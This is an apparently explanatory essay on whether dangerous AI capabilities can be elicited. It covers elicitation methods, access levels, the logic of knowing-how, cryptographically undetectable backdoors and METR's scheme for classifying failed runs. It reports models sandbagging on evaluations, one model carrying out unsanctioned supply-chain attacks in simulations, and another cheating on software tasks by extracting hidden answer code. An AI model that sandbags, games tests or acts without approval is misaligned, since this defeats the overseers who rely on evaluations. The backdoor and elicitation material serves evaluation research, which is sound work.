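# What Evaluators Can Know About Whether a Dangerous AI Capability Can Be Elicited

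## What it means for a dangerous capability to be elicitable

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Evaluators give the model tasks from the harmful activity, or harmless tasks that need the same skills, and score the results. AI developers run these tests on their own models before release, and outside bodies run them too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has evaluated the most advanced systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*. Outside evaluators often have little time. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock,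 Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, says that companies and governments partly rely on these evaluations in decisions about releasing a model. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which typically commit a developer to particular safeguards once its models reach a stated level of capability. That same year, several developers added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

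### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability is what a model can do at a stated level of performance, and a propensity is what it tends to do. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists the two separately, with operating autonomously among the capabilities and a tendency to make things up among the propensities. One experiment can bear on both. In September 2026, AISI reported that the model GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations. The attacks showed something about the model's skill, but the worry was about its propensity to act without approval.

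Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add classifiers, separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. The public uses the model with these safeguards in place. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, measures knowledge and refusal separately for this reason. A model may be able to provide hazardous information but refuse to, or it may refuse nearly every request and still produce usable content on the few it answers. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of inability. Evaluators who want to measure the capability itself ask for a "helpful-only" version, one without the training to refuse, and ask the developer to switch the classifiers off. The EU code also counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the model under assessment. Testing the protected product is worthwhile too, but it measures how well the safeguards hold.

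### Elicitation

Even without safeguards, a model rarely performs at its best in response to a plain question. Elicitation is the process of drawing out that best performance. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes the aim as unlocking or enhancing a model's latent abilities after training. Any prompt, tool setup, sampling scheme or further training used for this purpose is an elicitation procedure.

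Prompting changes only the text that the model receives, such as by asking it to split a task into steps. Tools give the model new ways to act. With a command line or a programming environment, a model that is unreliable at long arithmetic can write a program to do the calculation. Evaluators often combine tools with a scaffold, which is software that feeds the results of each step back to the model so it can work through a long task.

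Repeated sampling exploits the randomness in a model's answers. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Somebody still has to recognise the good answer among the bad ones, which is easy when the answer is a program that either runs or crashes, and hard when a mistake would only show up weeks later.

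Fine-tuning goes further and changes the model itself. It continues training on chosen examples, which alters the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. A little fine-tuning can remove a habit of refusing or accustom a model to an unfamiliar kind of task. A lot can teach it something new, and there is no sharp line between drawing out an existing ability and adding a new one. An evaluator worried about an actor who would fine-tune the model anyway may care less about that line than about how much the fine-tuning would cost.

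AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would have.

A harmless example shows how a model's score can rise without any change to its weights. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level academic questions, and evaluations of it commonly stop a model after about 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 100 of these questions and let them continue to 5 million tokens. The setup summarised earlier work when it grew too long, and the models could submit repeated answers, receiving only confirmation that each had been saved. The average score was 8.3 percentage points (±7.5) higher with the larger token budget than with the smaller one. When the models also received feedback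 on whether each answer was right, the rise was 15.5 points.

The scoring in that experiment was generous because any correct submission earned full credit, whereas a user without an answer key would have to pick out the right one. A larger budget also doesn't help on every test. The same treatment added about 0.3 points on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. But the exam results show that a score measures a model together with a procedure.

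Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, put this into an equation. They write the observed score on question i as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where θᵢ is the model's underlying capability on that question and εᵢ is random error. The terms between them are systematic shifts: s comes from the wording of the question, r from settings such as the degree of randomness in sampling, and g from the surrounding context, including any standing instructions. Running the test again and again averages the random error away and leaves the shifts where they were. A thousand runs with a bad prompt give a very precise estimate of how the model does with a bad prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, draw the blunt conclusion that a capability claim which omits the elicitation setup is only a claim about a testing configuration. Such omissions are common. In their audit of academic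 papers, about a fifth of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether the model's reasoning mode was on.

### Elicitability and its parameters

If scores depend on procedures, then asking whether a model can do a task is incomplete without specifying who is trying and with what. Let S(M, e, T) be the score of model M on task T under procedure e. A capability is elicitable if a stated kind of actor A, with access X and budget B, would more likely than not find and apply some e for which S(M, e, T) is at least a stated threshold τ. A capability can fail to meet this definition because no such procedure is within the actor's reach, or because one is but the actor would not find it.

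Changing any one of these parameters can change whether a capability counts as elicitable. For the budget, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which reports work with the security company Irregular, gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If the threshold is 20%, the capability is elicitable only on the larger budget. The budget also mattered in the measured results, where about 8% of the AISI tasks were solved only when it was raised from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, which many people can afford.

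The same notation defines the elicitation gap, the difference between the performance an evaluation obtained and the best an actor could obtain. If e₀ is the evaluator's procedure and the maximum runs over all procedures open to the actor, the gap is

max S(M, e, T) − S(M, e₀, T).

The evaluator observes only the term on the right, so the size of the gap is always an estimate. The gap can be negative when the evaluator has better tools than the actor in question. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models act on their own, already includes advice in its *autonomy evals guide* on estimating capabilities when there may be elicitation gaps.

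Access matters at least as much as budget. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels, and the table below shows who outside a laboratory has access similar to each. An API is the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's machines.

| Access | What it allows | Who has something like it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sending inputs and reading outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning | An ordinary API customer |
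| Grey-box | Seeing some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next words, and fine-tuning on chosen data | In part, a customer of a fine-tuning service |
| White-box | Reading and changing the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning towards any objective | Anyone who has downloaded or stolen the weights |

Suppose a developer sells API access to a model that has refusal training and classifiers. A customer can vary the prompts, add tools and try repeatedly, but only within the rate limits, past the classifiers, and until the developer closes the account. If the same person had the weights, there would be no classifiers or monitoring, and they could fine-tune the model for as long as their money lasted. A capability they could not elicit through the API may well be elicitable with the weights, even though the model, the task and the threshold are the same. Charnock and colleagues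 cite research in which methods that work on a model's internals uncovered dangerous capabilities that testing by input and output had missed entirely. They consider fine-tuning access especially valuable for evaluating open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

Whether an attacker can elicit a dangerous capability depends on more than access to the model's weights. AISI points out that would-be attackers also differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. A large model is of little use to someone who cannot run it, and an expert with API access may elicit more than a beginner who has the weights.

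According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code requires elicitation that matches the capabilities of potential misusers. Practice is looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's promise to scale its elicitation to the resources of the actors in its threat models, and notes that the developer could say more about what it takes those resources to be. A claim about whether a capability can be elicited needs to define the actor about as precisely as the EU code does in dealing with security against hostile groups. There, the code describes an adversary roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

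Most current third-party evaluations use black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), so outside evaluators often have fewer ways to elicit a dangerous capability than the actors who would worry them most.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

If the evaluator's procedure reaches the threshold, the model has the capability, and anyone who can run the same procedure can elicit it. The success must be genuine, though, and Bengio and colleagues warn that models sometimes find right answers by shortcuts and that scores mislead when test questions have leaked into the training data. Success with fine-tuning is also little evidence of what a customer who cannot fine-tune could elicit. An evaluator can check for these problems or state them.

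Now suppose that the procedure falls short. All that follows is that the best score within reach is at least as high as the one observed:

S(M, e₀, T) ≤ max S(M, e, T),

where the maximum runs over every procedure open to an actor with at least the evaluator's means. The score is a lower bound. The model may lack the capability. It is also possible that the prompt was poor, that a tool broke, or that the model was sandbagging, deliberately underperforming on the evaluation, which researchers have observed in experiments. Or the budget ran out. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* the example is a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model AISI tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a row of failures and learned very little about what the better models could do.

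The claim that a dangerous capability can be elicited is a claim that something exists, so evaluators can prove it with one example but cannot refute it by failing to find one. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that behavioural tests cannot set an upper bound on a model's capability unless the model cooperates. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that, in practice, tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

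Evaluators who report only what these results strictly establish can say after a success that they elicited the capability, and show a working procedure. After a failure, they can say only that they do not know whether it can be elicited. They would have to say this both about a weak model that skilled people have searched for months and about a strong one whose scores were still rising when the money ran out. Someone deciding whether to release the model would want to know which case applies. Can an evaluator without a working procedure still have good grounds for believing that some actor could elicit the capability?

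## Knowing that a method exists and knowing the method

The simplest elicitation procedure is a single input to the model. Let W(x) mean that input x works: given x, the model performs the task at or above the threshold. Let F(a, b, x) mean that a person or group a finds x within a budget b. An evaluator E who worries about an actor A could have any of these statements in mind (∃x reads "there is an x such that", ∧ is "and", and Pr is a probability):

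- Some input works: ∃x W(x)
- The actor would probably find one: Pr[∃x (F(A, b, x) ∧ W(x))] > ½
- The evaluator has found one: ∃x (F(E, b′, x) ∧ W(x)), where b′ is what the evaluator has spent

Some input will nearly always make a model produce a dangerous output, but this rarely matters. For example, a prompt can contain a finished piece of attack code and ask the model to repeat it. Only somebody who already had the code, and so didn't need the model, could write that prompt. The existence of an input that works therefore doesn't imply that an actor would find one.

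Even if an actor would find a working input, the evaluator may not have found one. The evaluator may have had less time, worse access or less skill, or may not have started looking.

An evaluator who has found a working input knows that one exists, but not necessarily that a given actor could find one. The actor may lack the evaluator's access, and the evaluator may have been lucky. A search that succeeds one time in fifty occasionally succeeds on its first run, and the evaluator then has an input that most people with the same budget would not have found.

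An evaluator may have good grounds for claiming that some working procedure is within a stated actor's reach (an existence claim) without being able to claim that a particular, identified procedure works (a method claim). Logicians have worked out fairly exactly what such a person knows and lacks.

### Knowing of a strategy

Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, start with a traveller at a fork in the road. One branch leads to prosperity and the other to death, and she has to take one without knowing which is which. She knows that a strategy for reaching prosperity exists, because one of the branches goes there, but she doesn't know how to get there. Naumov and Tao use separate symbols for having a strategy, knowing that one has a strategy and knowing how, and in their system the traveller can have the first two without the third.

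Under their strict definition of knowing how, the traveller knows how to reach prosperity only if a single choice gets her there in every situation she can't tell apart from her own. At the fork there are two such situations, prosperity on the left and prosperity on the right, and no single choice works in both. In a variant, going left leads to prosperity in both situations, so she knows how to get there even though she still can't tell which situation she is in. Similarly, if one prompt would work whichever explanation of the model's earlier failures is right, the evaluator doesn't need to find out which explanation is right.

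The difference comes down to the order of two symbols. Write K for "the evaluator knows that". Then

K ∃x W(x)

means that the evaluator knows that some input works, while

∃x K W(x)

means that there is some input of which the evaluator knows that it works. Philosophers call the former knowledge *de dicto*, about a statement, and the latter knowledge *de re*, about a thing. A doctor in *Strategically knowing how* (2017) has no test available to guide her choice of treatment. She knows that something would cure the patient, but there is no treatment of which she knows that it would.

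Anyone who knows that a particular input works also knows that some input works. The reverse doesn't hold, and *Inquisitive Logic as an Epistemic Logic of Knowing How* (2022) explains why in terms of the situations the knower can't rule out. Someone knows that a question has an answer if it has one in each of those situations, even if the answer differs between them, but they know the answer only if the same one is correct in all of them. The first condition is weaker, in the same way that everybody having a mother is weaker than everybody having the same mother.

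The symbols don't show how much the missing knowledge matters. In a game from *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies* (2014), one player picks a value, and a second player then picks one without knowing the first. The second player wins unless the two values match. She knows that a winning move exists but can't identify one. If there are a thousand values to choose from, she can pick at random and win 99.9% of the time, so her ignorance hardly matters. The traveller's ignorance matters much more, because guessing leaves her with an even chance of dying. An evaluator who knows only that some input works could be in either position or in a far worse one, depending on how rare the working inputs are.

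Whether a team knows a method also depends on who is on it. In one of Naumov and Tao's examples, agents a and b know that together they have a winning strategy but don't know what it is, while b and c, in the same state, know how to win. If a testing team lacks a method, that is evidence about that team, and replacing one member with a specialist might change the result. *Epistemic Skills* (2024) has a formula for a similar situation, in which an agent can know, with her current skills, that some set of further skills would let her reach the goal. An evaluator with no background in network intrusion could know, for example, that an experienced intruder's skills would let her elicit the capability from a model. The same logic distinguishes agents who can already tell which skills they would need from agents who could tell only once they had them.

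### What it takes to know how

The philosophical debate about know-how is older than these logics. Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, complained that philosophers either ignored knowledge of how to do things or tried to reduce it to knowledge of facts. He imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and maxim he can think of. The opponent could memorize them all and still play badly, because the right maxim might not occur to him when he needs it, or he might not see that it applies.

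Ryle supported this with a regress argument. If applying a fact intelligently required knowing a further fact about how to apply it, then applying that further fact would require another, and nobody could begin. His example is a pupil who understands the premises and conclusion of an argument but can't see that the conclusion follows from the premises. The teacher adds another premise, that if these premises are true, so is the conclusion. The pupil accepts it but still can't see that the conclusion follows. More premises of the same kind won't help him, because he lacks the ability to draw the inference.

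Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson revived the opposing view in 2001. On their account, as *Beyond knowing that* (2016) summarises it, a person knows how to do something if she knows of some particular way that it is a way to do it, and thinks of that way in what they call a practical mode of presentation. One argument for this view is grammatical. "Mary knows how to play the piano" looks like "Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper", and knowing where to find a newspaper is knowing a fact that answers a question. One answer is enough, so Mary knows how to make pasta if she knows one recipe.

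The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the replies on each side. Defenders of Stanley and Williamson's view answer the regress objection by pointing out that people use facts without first contemplating them, as a driver does when braking at a red light. A harder case for them is a learner whose swimming instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The learner now knows that this is a way to swim, but may still be unable to swim. Defenders add a "practical mode of presentation" that is meant to exclude such cases, since the learner doesn't grasp the way of swimming in the right, practical manner. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that this repair doesn't work, and other critics call the notion obscure.

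Philosophers disagree about what knowing how requires, but knowing that a method exists isn't enough on either Stanley and Williamson's account or Ryle's, so an evaluator doesn't need to settle the dispute. Stanley and Williamson require the person at least to know of some particular way that it works, ∃x K W(x). Someone who knows only that a way exists has no particular way in mind, under a practical mode of presentation or any other. Ryle requires the ability to do the thing. He thinks a person can have that ability without having learned the corresponding facts, but an evaluator whose every attempt fails has not shown it.

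The dispute does matter for judging what happens after a method gets out. If the method is a short piece of text, anyone who can copy and paste can use it, and the drowning swimmer is a poor comparison. Other procedures take judgement, such as choosing training examples or noticing on the second day of a long run that the model is pursuing an approach that won't work. A novice with written instructions for one of these may be a lot like Ryle's chess player. Some people also know how to do something but can't do it. Stanley and Williamson's side would say that a pianist who has lost her arms still knows how to play, and an evaluator might similarly know exactly which fine-tuning run would work but lack the access to carry it out.

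### Whether existence needs an example

Some mathematicians would object to claiming to know that something exists without being able to produce it. In constructive mathematics, "there exists" strictly means "we can construct", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* gives an interpretation in which asserting that an object with some property exists means having an algorithm that computes such an object, called a witness. Applied to AI evaluation, the objection would be that an evaluator without a working prompt cannot justifiably claim that one exists.

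Classical mathematicians can prove that something exists without finding an example, by assuming that it doesn't exist and deriving a contradiction. The game of Chomp illustrates this. Two players take turns at a rectangular bar of chocolate with a poisoned square in the bottom left corner. A player picks any remaining square and eats it along with everything above it and to its right, and whoever eats the poisoned square loses. The game can't end in a draw, so one of the players must have a winning strategy. Suppose the bar has more than one square and the second player has the winning strategy. If the first player opens by eating only the top right square, the second player must have a winning reply. But the first player could have opened with that reply and left the same position, since every opening move takes the top right square. The first player would then be winning, which contradicts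 the assumption, so the first player must have the winning strategy. The argument doesn't show what the winning first move is.

A constructivist can still accept this result because the game is finite. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, constructivists ask for an algorithm in principle, and someone could in principle find the winning move by working through every possible line of play. A model's possible inputs are also finite in number, because it accepts text only up to some maximum length, built from a fixed vocabulary. If running the model settles whether an input works, then trying every input is an algorithm, and good reason to think that some input works is also good reason to think that the algorithm would find one. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens, so nobody will ever try them all. Since an impossibly long search can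 satisfy the constructivist's demand, the demand can't separate the existence claims that should worry an evaluator from those that shouldn't.

A simpler reply is that evaluators work from evidence, and people often have excellent evidence for something they can't produce. A householder who comes home to a broken window and an empty jewellery box knows that there was a burglar without being able to name one. The objection is still partly right, because when nobody can produce the method, other people can't check the claim by running it. Whoever makes the claim therefore has to set out the evidence and state which actor and budget the claim is about.

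### The price of a search

Suppose that one of a million combinations opens a safe and that each try takes 5 seconds. Trying them all would take about 58 days, so a burglar who works through them in order will need about 29 days on average. He has a way to open the safe even though he starts out knowing only that some combination works.

Artificial intelligence research took up safes of this kind decades ago. Moore (1977), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, combined a logic of knowledge with a logic of actions. Notes from the University at Buffalo define "can" in this style, so that an agent can bring about a result if there is some action that the agent knows would bring it about. This is the *de re* form again. The burglar meets it, even though there is no combination that he knows opens the safe, because the notes also allow compound actions. An agent can do one thing after another,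 and can follow an instruction of the form "if P, do this, otherwise do that", provided that the agent knows whether P is true. "Dial 000000; if the door opens, stop; otherwise dial 000001", and so on to 999999, is therefore one long action, and the burglar knows that it ends with an open door.

So knowing that a method exists, together with having a test for success, is itself a method, though using it takes as much effort as the search requires. The burglar needs the test because he must be able to tell whether the door has opened to know when to stop. His tries also have to leave the safe as it was. The Buffalo notes include a rule that a wrong combination leaves a closed safe closed, so the burglar can cross it off and carry on. A safe that jams after ten wrong tries would stop him, and a developer who closes an account after ten suspicious prompts stops a customer in much the same way.

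The effort required varies enormously with what else the burglar knows or has. If k of N combinations work, and he tries them in random order without repeating any, he needs (N + 1)/(k + 1) tries on average. The table below gives the results of this and similar calculations for the same safe.

| Situation | Average search |
|---|---|
| One of a million combinations works | 29 days |
| 99 of the million work | 14 hours |
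| The burglar knows two of the six digits | 7 hours |
| A thousand identical safes, searched in parallel | 42 minutes |
| The dial clicks at each correct digit | 3 minutes |
| The combination has nine digits | 79 years |

The clicks make such a difference because they let the burglar solve the digits one at a time. An evaluator gets similar help from a test score that rises gradually as a prompt improves, but not from a test that reports only success or failure. The thousand identical safes are unrealistic for a burglar, but anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can run many copies of the model. Running copies in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total number of tries, so the computing bill stays the same.

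The definition of elicitability asks whether an actor would more likely than not succeed within the budget. A burglar with a weekend can try about 35,000 combinations, which gives him a 3.5% chance of opening the safe, while one with 30 days has a chance of about 52%. Both know the same thing about the safe, but only the second counts as able to open it. Either would search more persistently after learning from a reliable source that a six-digit combination does open the safe, which is why merely announcing that a method exists can be hazardous.

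### A trigger that exists and that nobody can find

When a combination is long enough, knowing that it exists does not help a searcher find it. Cryptographers design systems to have this property. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used cryptographic tools to build machine-learning models containing a trigger that nobody can find without the key.

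In one hypothetical case, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes the model's decision when an application contains a secret pattern. The company can then charge applicants to change a few insignificant digits in their forms so that the bank approves their loans. The bank can test the model on as many ordinary applications as it likes without detecting the backdoor.

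In the simplest version, the model contains a fixed check that an arbitrary input passes with probability 2^−n, where n might be 2,048. A tester with only black-box access will in practice never pass it by accident, but someone with the weights can read what the check requires and write an input that passes.

Goldwasser and colleagues then replace the fixed check with a digital signature. The owner signs messages with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signatures. Forging a signature without the secret key is infeasible, even after seeing genuine signatures on many other messages. The model contains only the public key, and it treats each input as a message with a possible signature attached. The signature is nearly always invalid, and the model behaves normally. When it is valid, the hidden mechanism determines the output.

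A reader of this model may well recognise the verification step. Unlike ordinary testers, they can then work out that the model has a backdoor and that triggering inputs exist, because whoever made the keys can sign any message. But they can't write such an input themselves. Suppose a signature is 256 bits long and only one is valid for a given message. There are about 10^77 candidates, and at a trillion tries a second the average search would take around 10^57 years.

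That figure covers only blind guessing, but the theorem also covers cleverer methods. It assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The usual candidate is multiplying two large prime numbers, which is quick, while recovering the primes from the product appears to be extremely hard. Much of modern cryptography relies on this assumption, and cryptographers know how to build signature schemes from any one-way function. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if the assumption holds, for every training procedure there is a backdoor that no efficient tester can detect by sending inputs and reading outputs. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original, even given the full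 description of the model. This is because an input that triggers the backdoor contains a valid signature, so anyone who could find one without the key could forge signatures. For the same reason, seeing other people's triggering inputs doesn't help anyone make a new one.

So the reader knows that some input works and can test whether a given input succeeds, but is no closer to a method for finding one. Only someone with the secret key can elicit the behaviour, and they can do it immediately. An evaluator who found such a step in a model would have reason to ask who holds the key, and little reason to worry that people without it would find the trigger.

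The theorem shows that a person can know for certain that a trigger exists and have no realistic prospect of finding it, but it is limited as evidence about dangerous capabilities. Its models are classifiers and similar predictors, and the hidden behaviour is a changed output, which is very different from help with a weapon. Somebody also has to plant the mechanism deliberately. Finally, the theorem is about inputs, but people who hold a model's weights can alter the model as well as prompt it. Researchers have used further training to unlock password-locked models, which are test models trained to hide a capability unless the input contains a set string.

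A second construction in the same paper hides even the existence of the backdoor. It applies to a simpler kind of model that learns from randomly generated features of the data. The company tampers only with the random numbers and otherwise runs the honest training procedure on the agreed data. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are computationally hard, no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from an honest one, even with access to all the weights and training data. The company can then use a triggering input while the evaluator has no way of knowing that one exists. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone using a classifier from an untrusted source has to accept the risk of a backdoor.

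The backdoor that uses tampered random numbers is better hidden than the signature-based one, but much easier to copy. Triggering it always means adding the same key to the input, so a person who sees one altered input can alter any other. A single leaked example could therefore give a complete method to an evaluator who hadn't known a trigger existed. With the signature, an evaluator could know for years that a trigger exists without ever having a method.

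### A scale of knowledge

Between knowing that something works and being able to show others how to do it, an evaluator can be in several positions. From least to most knowledge:

1. **Existence.** Some procedure works, and the evaluator can't say where to look. The reader of the signed model is here and will stay here.
2. **A family of methods.** The evaluator can describe a set of procedures that contains a working one. They might know that fine-tuning on a few hundred solved examples would be enough without knowing which examples.
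3. **A search at a known cost.** The evaluator has a family, a test for success, and an estimate of how much an actor would have to spend to succeed more often than not. The burglar with the six-digit safe is here before he touches the dial.
4. **A working method.** The evaluator has a procedure and has seen it reach the threshold.
5. **A method one can teach.** Other people who follow the evaluator's instructions get the same result.

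Evaluators can have a method that elicits a capability and still be wrong about why it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on know-how includes an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, in which Susie wants to annoy Joe and believes that her smoking will do it. He is annoyed every time she tries, but by her tapping on the cigarette packet, which she does without noticing. Susie can annoy Joe, but she doesn't know how she does it, and a friend who took her advice and smoked near Joe wouldn't annoy him. Evaluators can make the same mistake with a long prompt if they credit its careful instructions when a stray example near the end is what elicits the capability. The prompt still works on that model, but their explanation will mislead anyone who tries to adapt it to another. Removing parts of the prompt one at a time would have shown them the error.

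Evaluators don't always get evidence in the order of the list. A team might learn that a rival group with similar resources elicited the capability in three weeks, and so have a good idea of how much effort the search takes before it has any idea which family of methods works. Knowledge higher on the list also isn't always more useful to someone deciding whether to release a model. If the worry is a customer with an API key and a few hundred dollars, a sound estimate of what the search would cost that customer may be more useful than a working method that an evaluator found by chance using the weights, even if nobody has yet completed the search.

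## Inferring from failed attempts that better ones would succeed

An evaluator's own failed attempts are often the easiest evidence to get about how much effort such a search would take. Suppose a model fails twice to break into a test network. On the first run, a bug in the evaluator's software cut off half of the instructions. On the second, the model misunderstood how the network's login system worked and never recovered. Both runs score zero, but any competent programmer could fix the bug, while perhaps nobody could fix the misunderstanding. Similarly, a model may refuse two requests when it had a one-in-fifty chance of answering the first and a one-in-a-billion chance of answering the second.

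Evaluators can use these differences to sort failures by how easy they would be to fix, or to measure how close each failed prompt came to working and extrapolate from that.

### Sorting failures by cause

METR (2024) published guidelines for sorting failures, written mainly for tests of autonomous work. The goal was to measure what a model could do with moderate further elicitation effort "without requiring the evaluator to actually perform all of that elicitation upfront". The evaluator infers that some better attempt would succeed because particular failures look easy to fix.

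Evaluators begin with a development set of tasks, which they can experiment on freely, and a test set, which they use for the final score. They do some basic elicitation, such as fine-tuning the model to follow instructions and use tools. They also give it a command line, room to reason step by step, and a way to handle tasks too long for its context, the amount of text it can take in at once. If they have several versions of the model or the scaffold, they use the one that performs best.

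They then read the transcripts of the failed runs and sort the causes. METR calls a failure "spurious" if it has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. Examples include crashes, truncated instructions, refusals, and a habit of submitting unchecked answers with most of the budget unused. A "real" failure has no obvious fix. The model might reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, for example, or fail to use something it read earlier. A third category, "tradeoffs", covers failures that are easy to fix on any one task, but where the fix could cause trouble on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to hurry could make it careless on a short one.

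Some failures are hard to classify as spurious or real. METR suggests that a bad habit counts as spurious if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, and if the errors mostly go the same way. A model that always assumes a task is easier than it is has a habit that training can correct, whereas one that overestimates the difficulty of some tasks and underestimates that of others has poor judgement.

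On the development set, the evaluators fix every spurious failure and try in good faith to fix the rest. They stop once they have dealt with all the major causes, or with the five biggest if new ones keep appearing. Then they run the test set. If a spurious failure occurs there, they can fix it and rerun the task, patch it and let the run continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures still count as failures. Tradeoffs can be patched or counted as failures, but the evaluators have to decide during development which ones they will patch.

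### What the sorted counts support

Suppose that 10 of 40 runs succeed, 12 fail for fixable reasons and 18 are genuine failures. If a repaired run would succeed with probability q, the expected success rate after repairs is (10 + 12q)/40. Each common way of reporting the result implies a value of q.

| Treatment of the 12 fixable failures | Success rate | Value of q |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 10/40 = 25% | 0 |
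| Set them aside | 10/28 ≈ 36% | 0.36 |
| Count them as successes | 22/40 = 55% | 1 |

The 25% figure is right for an actor who has to use the evaluator's setup, bugs included, and is probably too low for anyone else. The 36% figure assumes that the 12 spoiled runs would have succeeded at the same rate as the other 28. That is reasonable if they were spoiled by something unrelated to the task, such as a server outage. But long runs have more chances to crash, and long tasks are often harder, so the spoiled runs might well have succeeded less often.

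The 55% figure assumes that each of those 12 runs would have succeeded without the fixable problem. This is plausible for a run that did the work but submitted it in the wrong format, and much less plausible for one that ended in a refusal at the start. Suppose the task has five stages and the model passes each with probability 70%. A run that refused before the first stage would have only a 17% chance of finishing if the refusal were removed, whereas a run that completed all five stages would succeed once its format was fixed. Evaluators who record how far each run got can estimate q much better than those who record only the cause of failure.

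Whether the value of q matters depends on the threshold for calling the capability elicitable. If the threshold is a 30% success rate, q only has to be about 0.17, which means two of the 12 repaired runs would have to succeed. An evaluator could reasonably claim that without repairing anything. At a threshold of 50%, ten of the 12 would have to succeed, so the evaluator should make the repairs. It is best to rerun all 40 tasks, because rerunning only the failures would replace unlucky results but keep lucky ones, which would inflate the success rate. Sampling error adds further uncertainty, since 10 successes in 28 runs give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 54%.

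The labels are debatable. Relabeling four runs from "real" to "fixable" raises the highest figure from 55% to 65%, and relabeling four the other way lowers it to 45%. A developer who wants a low score has a reason to call failures real. METR proposes that a third party read the transcripts and check the reason given for each failure. If the score drops substantially after evaluators exclude or redo runs, METR treats the drop as evidence of gaming. A low success rate even on easy tasks is another warning sign, because it suggests poor elicitation.

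The evaluators finish by stating that they know of no easy way to dramatically improve the model's performance. METR suggests testing this claim by having another team try. METR doesn't ask the evaluators to rule out every improvement, since a team that tried 100 strategies might well find one that works within a week.

None of the three rates is an upper limit. METR defines a real failure as one where it is unclear whether more work would help, so some of the 18 might also have succeeded with a better procedure. A sandbagging model's failures would also appear real. METR suggests running the whole procedure on a password-locked model to see whether the lock changes the final score.

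Little direct evidence supports the procedure. When METR published it, METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave as expected, and it described its recommendations as informed guesses. The procedure is also slow. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could complete it within a month, but outside evaluators often get far less time.

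### When the successes are in doubt

In June 2026, METR (2026) had a similar problem deciding how to count runs, this time ones that had apparently succeeded. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same agent setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

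METR reports results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

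The estimate of 71 hours is so uncertain because discarding the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks. The 36% figure in the example has the same weakness, since both methods assume that the missing runs resemble the remaining ones. A cheating run shows that the model could find the exploit, but not whether it could have done the task honestly. METR relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its competitors. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

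### Forecasting from the tail

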